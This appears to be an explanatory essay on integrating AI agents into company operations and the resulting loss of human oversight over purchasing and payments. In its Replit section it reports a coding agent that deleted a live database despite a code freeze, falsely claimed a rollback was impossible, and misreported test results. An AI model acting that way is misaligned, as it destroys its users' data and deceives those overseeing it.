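# Handing company operations to integrated AI systems, and the loss of human oversight over production and finance

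## Company operations and what it means to oversee them

Company operations are the recurring work a firm does to fill its orders: forecasting demand, adapting designs, buying parts, scheduling production, billing customers and paying suppliers. Separate departments usually do these jobs, and firms have automated pieces of each for decades. More recently, firms have begun to combine AI tools for separate jobs into integrated AI systems, in which the tools share data and trigger one another's actions across departments. SAP, a large German vendor of business software, sells a suite of AI agents for this purpose.

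Long before AI, managers handed purchasing and bookkeeping to people they could not watch all day, and over time they developed procedures for overseeing that work. The procedures assume that the work is done by people or by software following rules people wrote. An AI system fits neither description well, so a firm could keep all its approval signatures in place while its staff lose the ability to understand, check or stop what they sign. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count the gradual undermining of human agency among the systemic risks of AI, and one of their scenarios, "The Production Web", concerns an economy of largely automated firms.

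### One order at a pump manufacturer

A fictional manufacturer builds industrial pumps to order and receives 400 customer orders a day. Each order passes through six steps: a demand plan, a design change, a purchase, a production schedule, billing and payment. The demand plan is a forecast and isn't recorded as a transaction. The other five steps each produce one recorded transaction, for a total of 2,000 a day. A real firm would also record the arrival of goods and the supplier's invoice separately, but here they are documents attached to the payment. Three finance staff check these transactions: a billing clerk, a payables clerk who handles what the firm owes its suppliers, and a controller who runs the accounts.

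A team of three is small but not implausible. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Jake Shuster, finance chief of the healthcare company Garner Health, describes a firm of nearly 750 employees with four people in accounting and three in financial planning. They use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to produce most of their routine output, from bank reconciliations to the monthly close.

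Auditors typically learn how a firm like this works through a walkthrough, described in *AS 2201*, the internal control standard from the PCAOB, the board that regulates auditors of US public companies. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning employees at each important point. At the pump manufacturer, before it has any AI, a walkthrough might start with a chemical plant that wants a pump for acid, which would corrode the standard seal.

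| Step | Who decides | Who checks first | What stays on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand plan | The planner forecasts sales of acid pumps for the quarter | The operations manager | A forecast, no transaction |
| Design change | An engineer swaps in a resistant seal | A second engineer | The change to the parts list |
| Purchase | A buyer orders 50 seals at $90 each, $4,500 in all | The purchasing manager | The purchase order |
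| Production schedule | The scheduler gives the pump a slot on the line | The production manager | The production order |
| Billing | The billing clerk invoices the chemical plant | The controller | The customer invoice |
| Payment | The payables clerk proposes paying the seal supplier | The controller, who releases the money | The payment |

The pump needs one seal, but the buyer orders 50 because the forecast shows more acid pumps coming. If the planner has made a mistake, the warehouse ends up with surplus seals and the company pays for them. Department managers review most of these decisions first. The finance staff then check the five entries because each affects a cost or a price.

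All five entries sit in the firm's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, software that holds orders, stock, purchases and accounts in one place. The buyer's order appears at once as expected stock for the scheduler and as a coming bill for the payables clerk, without anyone retyping it.

If three finance staff split 2,000 entries evenly, each has about 667 to read. In an eight-hour day with no other work, that leaves 43 seconds per entry. The staff have never read them all closely and rely on controls instead.

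### What the controls do

An internal control is a procedure inside a firm that prevents or detects errors and fraud. The usual framework comes from COSO, a joint committee of five accounting and audit associations. COSO defines internal control more broadly, as a process run by the board, managers and staff that gives reasonable assurance about operations, reporting and compliance. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) explains that no system gives absolute assurance, because people make mistakes, controls cost money, and two colluding employees or one overbearing boss can defeat even a well-designed control.

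The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires US public companies to keep internal accounting controls. One requirement that bears directly on AI is that companies must execute transactions under management's "general or specific authorization". Management gives specific authorization when the purchasing manager signs a single order for seals, and general authorization when it sets a standing rule that buyers may reorder seals whenever stock falls below 20.

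The three-way match is the main check on purchasing. Before the firm pays for the seals, somebody compares its purchase order, the supplier's invoice and the delivery note on which the warehouse has confirmed what arrived (accountants usually call this a receiving report). Averkamp explains in *What is the three-way match?* that the comparison is meant to avoid paying incorrect and perhaps fraudulent invoices. Under the procedure in AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process*, staff book an invoice and schedule its payment only when all three documents agree. If the supplier bills for 50 seals and the warehouse counted 45, the payables clerk holds the payment and calls about the difference.

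Clerks used to do all this by hand. O'Reilly's *3–9. Automate Three-Way Matching*, from an older accounting handbook, calls the job "painfully slow" and cites the many exceptions. Now, according to LightSource's *Three-way match*, a software vendor's glossary entry, the ERP system makes the comparison, accepts differences within a tolerance, and flags the rest for people. With a tolerance of 2 percent, an invoice of $4,590 for the seals goes through without anyone seeing it.

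A person chose the 2 percent, though. In Microsoft's *Examples*, a set of worked matching policies for its business software, the controller requires matching for every unit of the company, and the accounting managers make sure every invoice is matched. So long before AI, the pump manufacturer was letting most of its supplier invoices through without close human review. Software applied a rule that a person had written, and the same documents always gave the same result.

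The match would be a weak check if one person produced all the documents. Segregation of duties is the rule that no one may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. At the pump manufacturer, the buyer orders, the warehouse clerk counts, the payables clerk compares and the controller pays. The Center for Audit Quality says this works because two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave, and because two people are less likely to make the same error. Both reasons depend on the two people working independently, so they may not apply to two AI agents built on the same model. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, told CFO Upside that several agents do not necessarily provide independent oversight if they share permissions or vulnerabilities.

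Small teams have always struggled to segregate duties. PCAOB accepts that a company with few accountants may have to use alternative controls, which the auditor must then judge on their merits. A finance department of three is close to that position. ERP software can make this easier. AGA's *Internal Controls* (2026), training slides from an association of government accountants, points out that an organisation can build many of its controls, including segregation of duties, into the ERP system. The pump manufacturer's system, for instance, blocks any login that created a purchase order from approving the payment for it.

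Oversight also relies on the audit trail, the records that let an outsider trace a figure back to the transaction and the decision behind it. Under US securities rules, public companies are expected to keep records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Starting from the $4,500 payment, an auditor can work back to the invoice, the delivery note, the purchase order and the purchasing manager's dated approval. The trail contains less about reasons. The ERP system doesn't show why the buyer ordered 50 seals rather than 30, so the auditor has to ask her, and she answers from memory or finds the email. Under the PCAOB's standard, such questions are part of the walkthrough, but inquiry alone is not enough to show that a control works.

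### Agents and delegation

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps in other software to reach a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a similar definition and distinguishes autonomy from agency, which people often confuse. It defines autonomy as how far the designers let an agent operate without its user. Agency is the capacity to carry out an intention, and it depends heavily on the tools the agent can use.

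An agent that recalculates stock levels all night unsupervised has a lot of autonomy but can do little harm by itself. An agent that can issue purchase orders and pay invoices, but asks for approval each time, has more agency and less autonomy. A firm can limit either an agent's agency or its autonomy. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can choose to keep even a very capable agent under close supervision.

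COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts generative AI with the older, rule-based bots that its earlier guidance covered. Generative AI's outputs are probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so COSO advises firms to treat them as claims that need validation and to name an owner for every tool. The uses it lists include matching supplier invoices to purchase orders and running agents that pull ledger data, perform reconciliations, assign follow-up tasks and pass exceptions to staff.

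In the case of the seals, an agent could read a badly scanned delivery note, work out that "seal, acid res., 50" and "acid-resistant seals, qty 50" are the same goods, and clear the exception in a second, when the payables clerk would have taken ten minutes. It could also clear an exception that it should have left alone, and that mistake may not trace back to any written rule.

Delegation means giving a system the power to act on the firm's behalf, whether or not a person checks each action. Most delegation so far is partial. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and autonomy scales, reports that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

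### Understanding, checking, and stopping or reversing

Human oversight is people's ability to understand what the system does, check it, and stop or reverse it. The EU's AI Act has a longer list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 4 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily. The rest of the paragraph, which SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide* reproduces, adds the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Purchasing software is not obviously high-risk under the Act, but these are still the right abilities to ask about.

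Understanding the order of 50 seals means that someone at the firm can explain the quantity using the forecast, the stock level and the supplier's delivery time. Checking it means comparing it with evidence that the system did not itself produce, such as a warehouse clerk's count, and not with a stock figure that the same system recorded an hour earlier.

An order gets harder to stop or reverse as it moves along. Until the supplier accepts it, the buyer can usually withdraw at no cost. After that there is normally a contract, and cancelling may require the supplier's consent or a fee. Once the money has left the bank, the firm has to ask for it back. To stop the whole system, a firm also needs a fallback, meaning the people, skills and records to keep working without it. A production manager will be reluctant to stop the system if doing so halts 400 orders a day and nobody left can schedule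 production by hand.

A person can have one of these abilities without another. At the top of their autonomy scale, Feng and colleagues describe a user who can read the agent's activity logs and shut it down entirely, but cannot intervene in any other way. Such a user can stop the agent but may not know when to. An engineer might instead understand the purchasing agent well but learn of a bad order only on delivery, too late to prevent it.

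### Five levels of delegation

Scales of automation go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their development through the levels of driving automation to the scale of Feng and colleagues, which defines each level by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of the accounting-software company Aptitude Software, gave CFO Upside a simpler scale for finance: analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing an entry for a person to approve, and acting autonomously.

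It helps to sort a firm's transactions into five levels by who holds the authority. The same purchase, 50 acid-resistant seals at $90, illustrates each level.

1. The system suggests. It shows the buyer that seals will run out in nine days and proposes ordering about 50. She settles the number, picks the supplier and writes the order.
2. The system prepares work for approval. It fills in the whole purchase order, supplier and price included. The buyer reads it and corrects it, the purchasing manager signs, and the buyer sends it.
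3. The system acts after approval. The purchasing manager presses a button. The system sends the order to the supplier, books the expected delivery and updates the production schedule.
4. The system acts alone within limits. The firm has allowed it to buy from approved suppliers, up to $5,000 an order. The seals cost $4,500, so the order goes out and nobody looks at it. An order for 60 seals, at $5,400, would wait for the manager.
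5. The system sets the limits. Acid pumps are selling well and orders above $5,000 keep piling up in the manager's queue, so the system raises the limit to $8,000. The order for 60 seals now goes out too.

Going from level 2 to level 3 is a bigger change than it looks, even though a person approves in both cases. At level 2 the buyer still has to handle the document, while at level 3 one click sets off several actions in different departments. Feng and colleagues warn of rubber-stamping at the "approver" level of their own scale. They also raise the difficult question of how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

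Level 4 extends a kind of authorization that companies already use. A reorder rule in an ERP system is a general authorization, and a tolerance on the three-way match is a similar limit. The agent adds discretion within the limit over which supplier to use, how many units to order and when to order them. People still approve the limit but no longer approve each order.

At level 5 the system sets its own limits and so determines which of its future purchases a person will see. It is then hard to say whose general authorization covers the 60 seals. A firm can also reach this point gradually, as the system proposes new limits and the controller accepts them. After twenty sensible proposals, she accepts the next without opening the calculation, although on paper the firm is still at level 4.

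A firm can also operate at several levels at once. The pump manufacturer might run demand planning at level 4, purchasing at level 3 and payment at level 2. Berkon said an AI system might prepare or initiate a payment request, but that this should not automatically let it approve and execute the payment. She said large or unusual payments should always need a human approval or several independent authorizations.

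A firm can move up these levels without ever deciding to give up oversight. The pump manufacturer's board would probably not vote to let software set its own spending limits, but its managers could easily raise a limit or stop requiring a second signature, each time for a decent reason and in a way they could undo.

There are serious reasons to think this need not end badly. Each of those moves is a setting, and the firm can allow only a named person to change it. Firms have used automated matching for years while their controllers continued to set the tolerance. If autonomy is a design decision, a capable system can stay at level 2 for as long as its owner likes. Paqvalén wants a human approval step on AI-prepared entries before he would consider anything more autonomous. He did not say what would persuade him to remove that step.

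## How AI tools are joined into one system and how errors pass between them

The five levels of delegation describe one decision at a time, such as whether to order 50 seals. A pump order involves six decisions, and most of them depend on an earlier one. At the pump manufacturer, people pass on the results. The planner sends the buyer a forecast, and the warehouse clerk gives the payables clerk a signed delivery note. When a firm joins its AI tools, software passes on the results, which is faster. But some of the firm's checks consisted only of the buyer or the payables clerk looking at the document they received.

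### The parts of a joined system

SAP's Autonomous Suite, announced in May 2026, is a good example because SAP has described its parts in some detail. Its competitors are working on similar products, and IDM's *SAP Bets ERP Future On Agentic Workflows* mentions overlapping announcements from Oracle, Microsoft, Workday and Salesforce.

AI tools need shared data before they can work as one system. To buy seals sensibly, an agent needs the stock level, the open customer orders, the supplier's prices and the production schedule, and many firms keep these in different places. In PYMNTS's *Agentic B2B Is Here. Are Your Contracts and Invoices Ready?*, Lee An Schommer of Billtrust, which sells billing software, says companies run three ERP systems on average. SAP's remedy for this is a common data layer called Business Data Cloud. Manoj Swaminathan, who heads the suite, told customers in October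 that no AI can make up for a broken data model, according to *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action* (Taylor, 2026) on SAP's own news site.

Agents then need a map of the firm's entities and processes. An agent can't tell from the data alone that "seal, acid res." in the warehouse records and a part number in the engineer's list refer to the same object, or that a certain delivery belongs to a certain purchase order. SAP's map is the Knowledge Graph, which covers more than 7 million data fields. In TechTarget's *SAP unveils agentic AI tools to partially automate ERP suite*, Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, says that a language model picks the right process from thousands, the graph selects the data, and the software checks identity and authorization rules before it shares the result.

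Klein overstated the benefit of this context when he told customers that Joule, SAP's AI assistant, "doesn't guess". A good map should make wrong lookups rarer, but a language model still has to interpret the request, and a mistake in the map would reach every agent that uses it.

The next part is the orchestrator, which splits a goal into tasks and assigns them to agents. SAP calls its orchestrators Joule Assistants. In its guide to the May announcements, SAP describes a Financial Closing Assistant that coordinates separate agents for posting entries, checking them, estimating costs that suppliers haven't billed yet, and reconciling accounts between companies in the same group. An employee states the outcome she wants, and the assistant selects the agents.

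The specialised agents below it have narrow jobs. SAP's slides list a few that a pump manufacturer could use: Demand Sync, Cash Application and n-Way Match. n-Way Match appears to be the three-way match extended to more documents.

An agent's write access to the ERP system matters most for oversight. An agent that can only read the stock figures may give bad advice to a buyer, who must still decide whether to act on it. With write access, the agent can create the purchase order itself. Techzine, a trade publication, calls this a fundamental shift from software that records what people have done to software that does the work. SAP says its agents stay inside the fixed workflows of its existing applications, following the same rules and leaving the same audit trail as before. Customers choose how much autonomy to allow in each process.

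For sensitive procedures, SAP also lets an agent trigger a workflow in n8n, a tool that runs a prescribed sequence of steps by ordinary rules. *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents* (Dotson, 2026) cites Ted Way, a product chief at SAP, who explained that some work needs the same five steps in the same order every time. The fixed sequence guards against a skipped approval but not against a wrong number from the agent. If the agent enters 500 seals instead of 50, the workflow will order 500. In its first-quarter product notes, SAP (2026) calls agents and humans the only "non-deterministic operators" of business software, and in the next sentence promises repeatable results every time. Both can be true only if the first claim refers to the agent's choices and the second to the workflow.

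The final part connects the firm's agents to agents elsewhere. SAP uses two open standards, one that lets agents reach tools and data and one that lets them call other agents. Help Net Security's *SAP unveils Autonomous Enterprise for AI-driven business operations* lists Google Cloud and Microsoft as partners for the second. Outside agents must enter through a gateway where the customer can enforce its rules and monitor traffic. Links between trading partners also need documents that software can read without interpretation, but PYMNTS notes that most contracts and invoices are still ambiguous texts written for people. Where such links exist, buyers have less time to withdraw an order at no cost, because a supplier's sales agent might accept it in two seconds.

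### What SAP announced and what its customers run

In April 2026 SAP counted just over 40 specialised agents. A month later it announced a suite in which more than 50 assistants would direct over 200 agents, or 224 by TechTarget's count. Taylor reports that by October 7 Klein was saying SAP had created more than 20 assistants and over 200 agents since May, and aimed for more than 400 agents by the end of the year. By those figures, SAP had created most of the agents it announced in May and perhaps half of the assistants meant to direct them.

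According to its May guide, SAP planned to release its billing and financial closing assistants in the second quarter, invoicing in June, and buying and receiving in September. It planned the Governance Assistant, which monitors risk and helps internal auditors test controls, for the fourth quarter. A customer that switched on each assistant as it came out would have automated its purchasing and invoicing before it had the tool for checking them.

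Customers describe something more modest than the announcements. In its press release of October 6, *SAP Puts the Autonomous Enterprise to Work*, SAP (2026) quotes several:

- Novartis, the drug company, had recently launched a pilot of the assistant for finding suppliers and comparing bids.
- Morgan Foods, with about 1,000 employees, was still "putting the pieces in place".
- Nestlé says the accounts receivable assistant can rank overdue customer accounts and recommend the next action to finance staff.
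- PwC uses the billing assistant to spot possible errors early.
- Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, a German engineering company, gets answers from its ERP data in seconds that used to take up to an hour.

Nearly all of this is at level 1 or 2 of the five-level scale, meaning the system suggests or prepares and a person decides. None of these customers describes a system that takes an order from forecast to payment by itself. SAP reports that its own 110,000 employees use Joule Work, the new interface, and that productivity in finance, purchasing and personnel has risen by about 20 percent, but it doesn't say how much of that work runs without approval.

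Interest among other customers is hard to judge. Klein told analysts that hundreds of them had taken out new subscriptions to get Joule, according to Wheatley's *SAP delivers record quarterly revenue as its autonomous enterprise strategy picks up* (2026). The next day, LeMagIT's *SAP et l'IA* (2026) found few French-speaking users starting AI projects in their ERP systems. The German-speaking user group's investment survey, covered in ap Verlag's *SAP*, found that more firms still chose to run SAP's current ERP system on their own servers than in the cloud. Firms that use their own servers get only selected AI features, and only if they commit to moving most of their systems to SAP's cloud.

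In *SAP expands Joule into an agentic work layer* (Dotson, 2026), Swaminathan calls autonomy a journey and says people need tools to observe and trust the agents before delegating to them. He doesn't claim that customers have already handed over their operations. So the fully integrated company is, for now, mostly a product plan, although the parts exist and a customer can connect them one at a time.

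### The pump order without its handovers

Suppose the pump manufacturer connects all of them and runs most steps at level 4, where the system acts alone within limits. The chemical plant orders its acid pump. A demand agent adds the order to the forecast, and a design agent replaces the standard seal with a resistant one. The firm still requires a second engineer to approve design changes, so the order waits for him. Once he approves the change, the purchasing agent orders 50 seals for $4,500, which is under its $5,000 limit. A scheduling agent books time on the line. When the seals arrive, the system records the delivery, matches it with the purchase order and the supplier's invoice, and pays the supplier. When the pump ships, a billing agent invoices the chemical plant.

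| Handover between people | What the receiver might have noticed | In the joined system |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sends the forecast to the buyer | A quantity far above what these customers usually take | Gone: the purchasing agent reads the forecast |
| Engineer tells the buyer about the new seal | A part that is expensive or slow to arrive | Gone: the agent reads the parts list |
| Buyer takes the order to the purchasing manager | A second order for the same thing | Gone for orders up to $5,000 |
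| Buyer gives the scheduler a delivery date | A supplier who is always late | Gone: the scheduling agent reads the date |
| Warehouse clerk gives the delivery note to the payables clerk | Missing or damaged seals | Depends on whether anyone still counts |
| Production tells the billing clerk that the pump is ready | A price that leaves out the dearer seal | Gone: shipment triggers the invoice |
| Payables clerk gives the payment list to the controller | An odd total | Gone if payment follows approval automatically |

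The last row corresponds to a product, SAP Pay, which SAP announced in October. It can pay a supplier automatically once the customer has approved the invoice. If the matching agent gives that approval, no person is involved between delivery and payment.

In the warehouse, SAP's Receiving Assistant can create goods receipts automatically. Whether the three-way match catches a short delivery depends on where the quantity on the receipt comes from. Suppose 45 seals arrive, but the supplier's shipping notice and invoice both list 50. If a clerk counts the seals and enters 45, the match would flag the difference. A system that copies the quantity from the shipping notice would record 50, and the match would miss the shortage because the receipt and the invoice both use the supplier's figure.

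Even when the count is honest, matching the documents can miss errors that the handovers used to catch. Say a distributor emails to ask what 100 acid pumps would cost next year, and the demand agent records this as an order for 100 pumps this quarter. The purchasing agent then buys 100 more seals in two orders of 50, each within its limit for a single order. The seals arrive, the supplier bills for them correctly, and the documents all match, so the firm pays $9,000 for seals it doesn't need. Meanwhile, the scheduling agent has reserved weeks of production line time for pumps nobody ordered, which delays real customers' orders.

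A three-way match could not have caught this error, whether or not people did the matching. But a buyer who had handled six pumps a year with that distributor might well have called the planner.

Joining the tools also prevents errors, such as mistyped part numbers, because staff no longer enter the data by hand. SAP's *The Future of the Enterprise Is Autonomous* (2026) reports that LC Waikiki, a fashion retailer, halved its manual errors after building a Joule tool that answers staff questions about purchase orders and other records. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but a drop in errors is plausible. Joining tools probably replaces many small, isolated errors with fewer that spread further.

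### Six steps at 99 percent

If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, the chance that an order comes out entirely right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. For six steps at 99 percent:

0.99^6 ≈ 0.941

94.1 percent of orders come out right, and about 23 of the 400 go wrong each day. If each step were right 95 percent of the time, 106 orders would go wrong. At 99.9 percent, between two and three would. To have only one wrong order a day, each step would have to be right about 99.96 percent of the time.

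This assumes nobody corrects any errors. If people at the handovers caught half of the wrong orders, about 12 would remain. The figure for a manual firm therefore includes some correction, which a joined system has to provide in another way.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because steps that use the same data or the same model will often fail on the same orders. In the extreme case, where all six steps fail together, only 1 percent of orders go wrong, or four a day. That is fewer than if the steps failed independently, but these four orders are wrong at every step from the forecast to the payment, so comparing one step with another won't reveal them.

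Failures can also cluster in time. One forecast covers many pumps, so a bad forecast can affect every acid pump in the quarter, as can a faulty software update. An average of four wrong orders a day could mean four every day, or 99 days with no errors followed by one on which all 400 orders are wrong. Three finance staff can handle four wrong orders a day, but probably not 400 at once.

Some errors also accumulate. A wrong opening balance carries over into the next month's accounts, and AI models that kept books in tests have built up errors this way from month to month.

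### Why a second agent may not help much

The obvious way to reduce errors is to have a second agent check the first agent's work. Suppose the first agent prepares the pump manufacturer's 2,000 daily transactions and gets 1 percent of them, or 20, wrong. If the second agent reviews them and misses 10 percent of the errors, two bad transactions get through each day, and the error rate falls to 0.1 percent.

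Now suppose that both agents use the same model, and the checker misses 60 percent of the maker's errors. The error rate falls only to 0.6 percent, and 12 errors get through. The 60 percent is an assumption for this example, but there are good reasons to expect a high number. If the model reads a smudged "50" on a delivery note as "60", it will probably read it as "60" again when it checks. If it misreads the firm's discount rules, it will probably repeat that mistake too.

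The important number is the chance that the checker misses an error *given that the maker made it*. A vendor could truthfully report that its checker catches 90 percent of the errors that testers planted, and the customer would still not know this number, because testers don't plant the errors that the model fails to detect. A third agent on the same model would have the same weakness. If its misses were independent, the rate would fall to 0.36 percent, but the remaining errors are ones the model has already failed to detect.

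Some evidence suggests that AI models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time (a different quantity from the 60 percent above). Models from the same provider had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. A checker from another provider should therefore help, but it may still make many of the same errors.

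It isn't entirely clear whether SAP's customers can easily mix models. After the May conference, Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* described Anthropic's Claude as the suite's primary reasoning model and warned of concentration risk. In October, Klein said SAP was "not committing to a preferred model" and that Joule connects to more than 70 models, according to The Straits Times' *Germany's SAP hits $14.3 billion quarterly revenue milestone, lifts 2026 view*. A customer that builds its own checking agent can choose a different model for it, but this takes deliberate effort, and a three-person finance department may not know that it's worth doing.

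### Changing one part changes others

Firms and vendors keep improving the parts of these systems, which causes further problems. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt, Golovin and colleagues, then at Google, is the standard account of these problems in components that learn their behaviour from data. Programmers can often change the inside of an ordinary software component safely as long as its inputs and outputs keep the same form. A learned component can't be isolated in this way, because it blends all its inputs and its behaviour depends on their statistical patterns. If one input shifts, the component may start to use all the others differently. The paper's name for this is the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

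Suppose the pump manufacturer's demand agent always forecasts about 10 percent too high, and the purchasing agent has learned from past results to order 10 percent less than the forecast. When the forecast is 100 seals, it orders 90, which is the right number. Then the vendor improves the demand agent, which now correctly forecasts 90. The purchasing agent still takes off 10 percent and orders 81, so the better forecast leaves the firm short of seals. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade, and warn that such cascades can leave a system in which improving any single part makes the whole worse.

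They also describe undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a component's output without its owner's knowledge. The demand agent might save a score for how urgently each customer needs a pump. A developer working on billing finds the score and uses it to decide who gets a discount. Nobody records this. A year later the planner makes a seemingly harmless change to how the agent calculates urgency, and it changes the firm's prices. The planner has no reason to look at prices, and the billing clerk, who might notice, doesn't know the score exists.

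The 2015 paper deals mainly with models that a firm trains itself. An agent built on a large language model usually doesn't retrain every night on the firm's sales, so the first problem may be milder. But it returns whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model or someone rewrites an agent's instructions, and with 70 models to choose from this could happen often. Undeclared consumers may become more common, because an agent that can search shared data can find the score without a developer's help. SAP sells a central inventory of a firm's agents, which is a sensible start, but it is harder to know which agents rely on which numbers than to know which agents exist.

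### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined why accidents happen in systems such as nuclear plants, chemical works and shipping. He described a system as having complex interactions when its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. A system is tightly coupled when its steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, and people can't easily delay a step or improvise a substitute. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have serious accidents from time to time however careful its staff are, because small failures will combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them.

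Perrow put most manufacturing among the loosely coupled industries with simple interactions. At the pump manufacturer, for example, a purchase order sits in a tray until the manager comes back from lunch, and there are a few spare seals on the shelf. Payments go out once a week, so the controller has several days in which a supplier might call to say that an invoice was wrong. This slack costs money, but it gives people time to find mistakes. An efficient joined system removes the slack, while shared data and undeclared consumers make interactions more complex. The firm's office therefore moves some way towards the tightly coupled, complex systems that worried Perrow.

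Some researchers doubt that such accidents are unavoidable. Todd La Porte and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are among the most tightly coupled organisations, and found very few accidents. They credited constant training, redundancy, and letting staff of any rank stop an operation. If they are right, a firm can run a joined system safely, but this takes more skilled attention than before, even though most firms buy these systems to reduce the attention needed.

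### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of an error in its order-routing software. The software contained no AI, but the case is still one of the best-documented examples of an automated process going out of its owners' control, because the SEC, the US securities regulator, investigated and published a detailed order the following year.

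Knight's router took a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the market until it had filled the parent. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when it had filled a parent order, and nobody retested the function.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote new code and reused a flag, a simple on-off marker in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician then missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. According to Feldman's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, no second technician checked the work.

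When the market opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and triggered the old function, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had its counter. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, the SEC says in its press release, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had never connected it to anything that could block an order.

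Staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but didn't know why. Trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg too, and the losses grew faster.

Knight's staff had the authority to stop the system at any time, but they didn't understand it well enough to know what to stop, and they had only minutes to work it out. The pump manufacturer trades far more slowly. There, the equivalent of the reused flag would be a field in a purchase order that an old agent still reads. Losses would usually build up over days, which gives a controller a much better chance of working out what to stop, though she would still need to know that the old agent exists.

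### Zillow Offers: one model, thousands of houses

Zillow, which runs a popular American property listings website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell within months. The business, called Zillow Offers, depended on software that forecast sale prices. In February 2021, Zillow began using its public price estimate, the Zestimate, as an initial cash offer for some homes. It had built the Zestimate to tell curious owners what their houses might be worth. An error in the estimate could now lead Zillow to offer the wrong price for a house, as well as mislead visitors to the website.

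In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. On November 2 it announced that it would close its home-buying business and lay off about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

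The errors weren't independent, because all the offers relied on the same forecasts and the whole market cooled at once. If they had been, overpayments on some houses would have cancelled underpayments on others, and 9,680 purchases would have been quite safe. Sellers made the problem worse. They turn down offers that are too low and accept those that are too high, so even a model that is right on average overpays on the houses it buys. The pump manufacturer's purchasing agent faces a mild form of this problem whenever it negotiates prices, because suppliers will be quickest to accept the offers that overpay them most.

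How much of this was the software's fault is debatable. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had raised the offers to buy more houses and catch up with a rival, Opendoor. A shortage of builders also delayed renovations, so houses stayed unsold for longer and prices had to be forecast further ahead. Opendoor also priced houses by algorithm, and it kept operating. A fair reading is that people pushed the system beyond what its forecasts could support, and that linking the forecasts to purchases let them do so several thousand times before they saw the results.

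### Replit's agent deletes a live database

The third case does involve an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an American software company. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and told the agent not to make changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

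When asked whether the data could be restored, the agent said a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. He also complained that the agent had earlier filled the application with invented data and misreported test results.

The freeze existed only as an instruction in a chat. The agent could still delete the database because Replit hadn't separated the development copy from the live one. In Feng and colleagues' terms, Lemkin had limited the agent's autonomy but not its agency. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically and add a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code.

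This was one man's trial project, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The false statement about the rollback is more worrying for a firm that gives an agent write access to its ERP system. Until Lemkin tried the rollback himself, his only information on whether he could undo the damage came from the agent that had caused it. SAP's design addresses the technical side of this problem. IDM reports that SAP isolates each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with its own rules about what the agent may reach.

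Lemkin got his records back because stored data can be restored. If a purchasing agent orders 100 unnecessary seals, the pump manufacturer can restore yesterday's copy of its ERP system within the hour, but the supplier will still have the order and may have shipped it.

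## Why decisions pass to the system and how far this has gone

A purchase order is hard to take back once the supplier has it, so a careful firm would want someone to read each one before it goes out. The pump manufacturer does this at level 3 of the five-level scale, where the system sends an order only after the purchasing manager approves it. As the agents get faster, her approval takes up a larger share of the total time, which gives the firm more reason to drop it. Even if the firm keeps the approval step, she may no longer decide very much.

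### Approval becomes the slowest step

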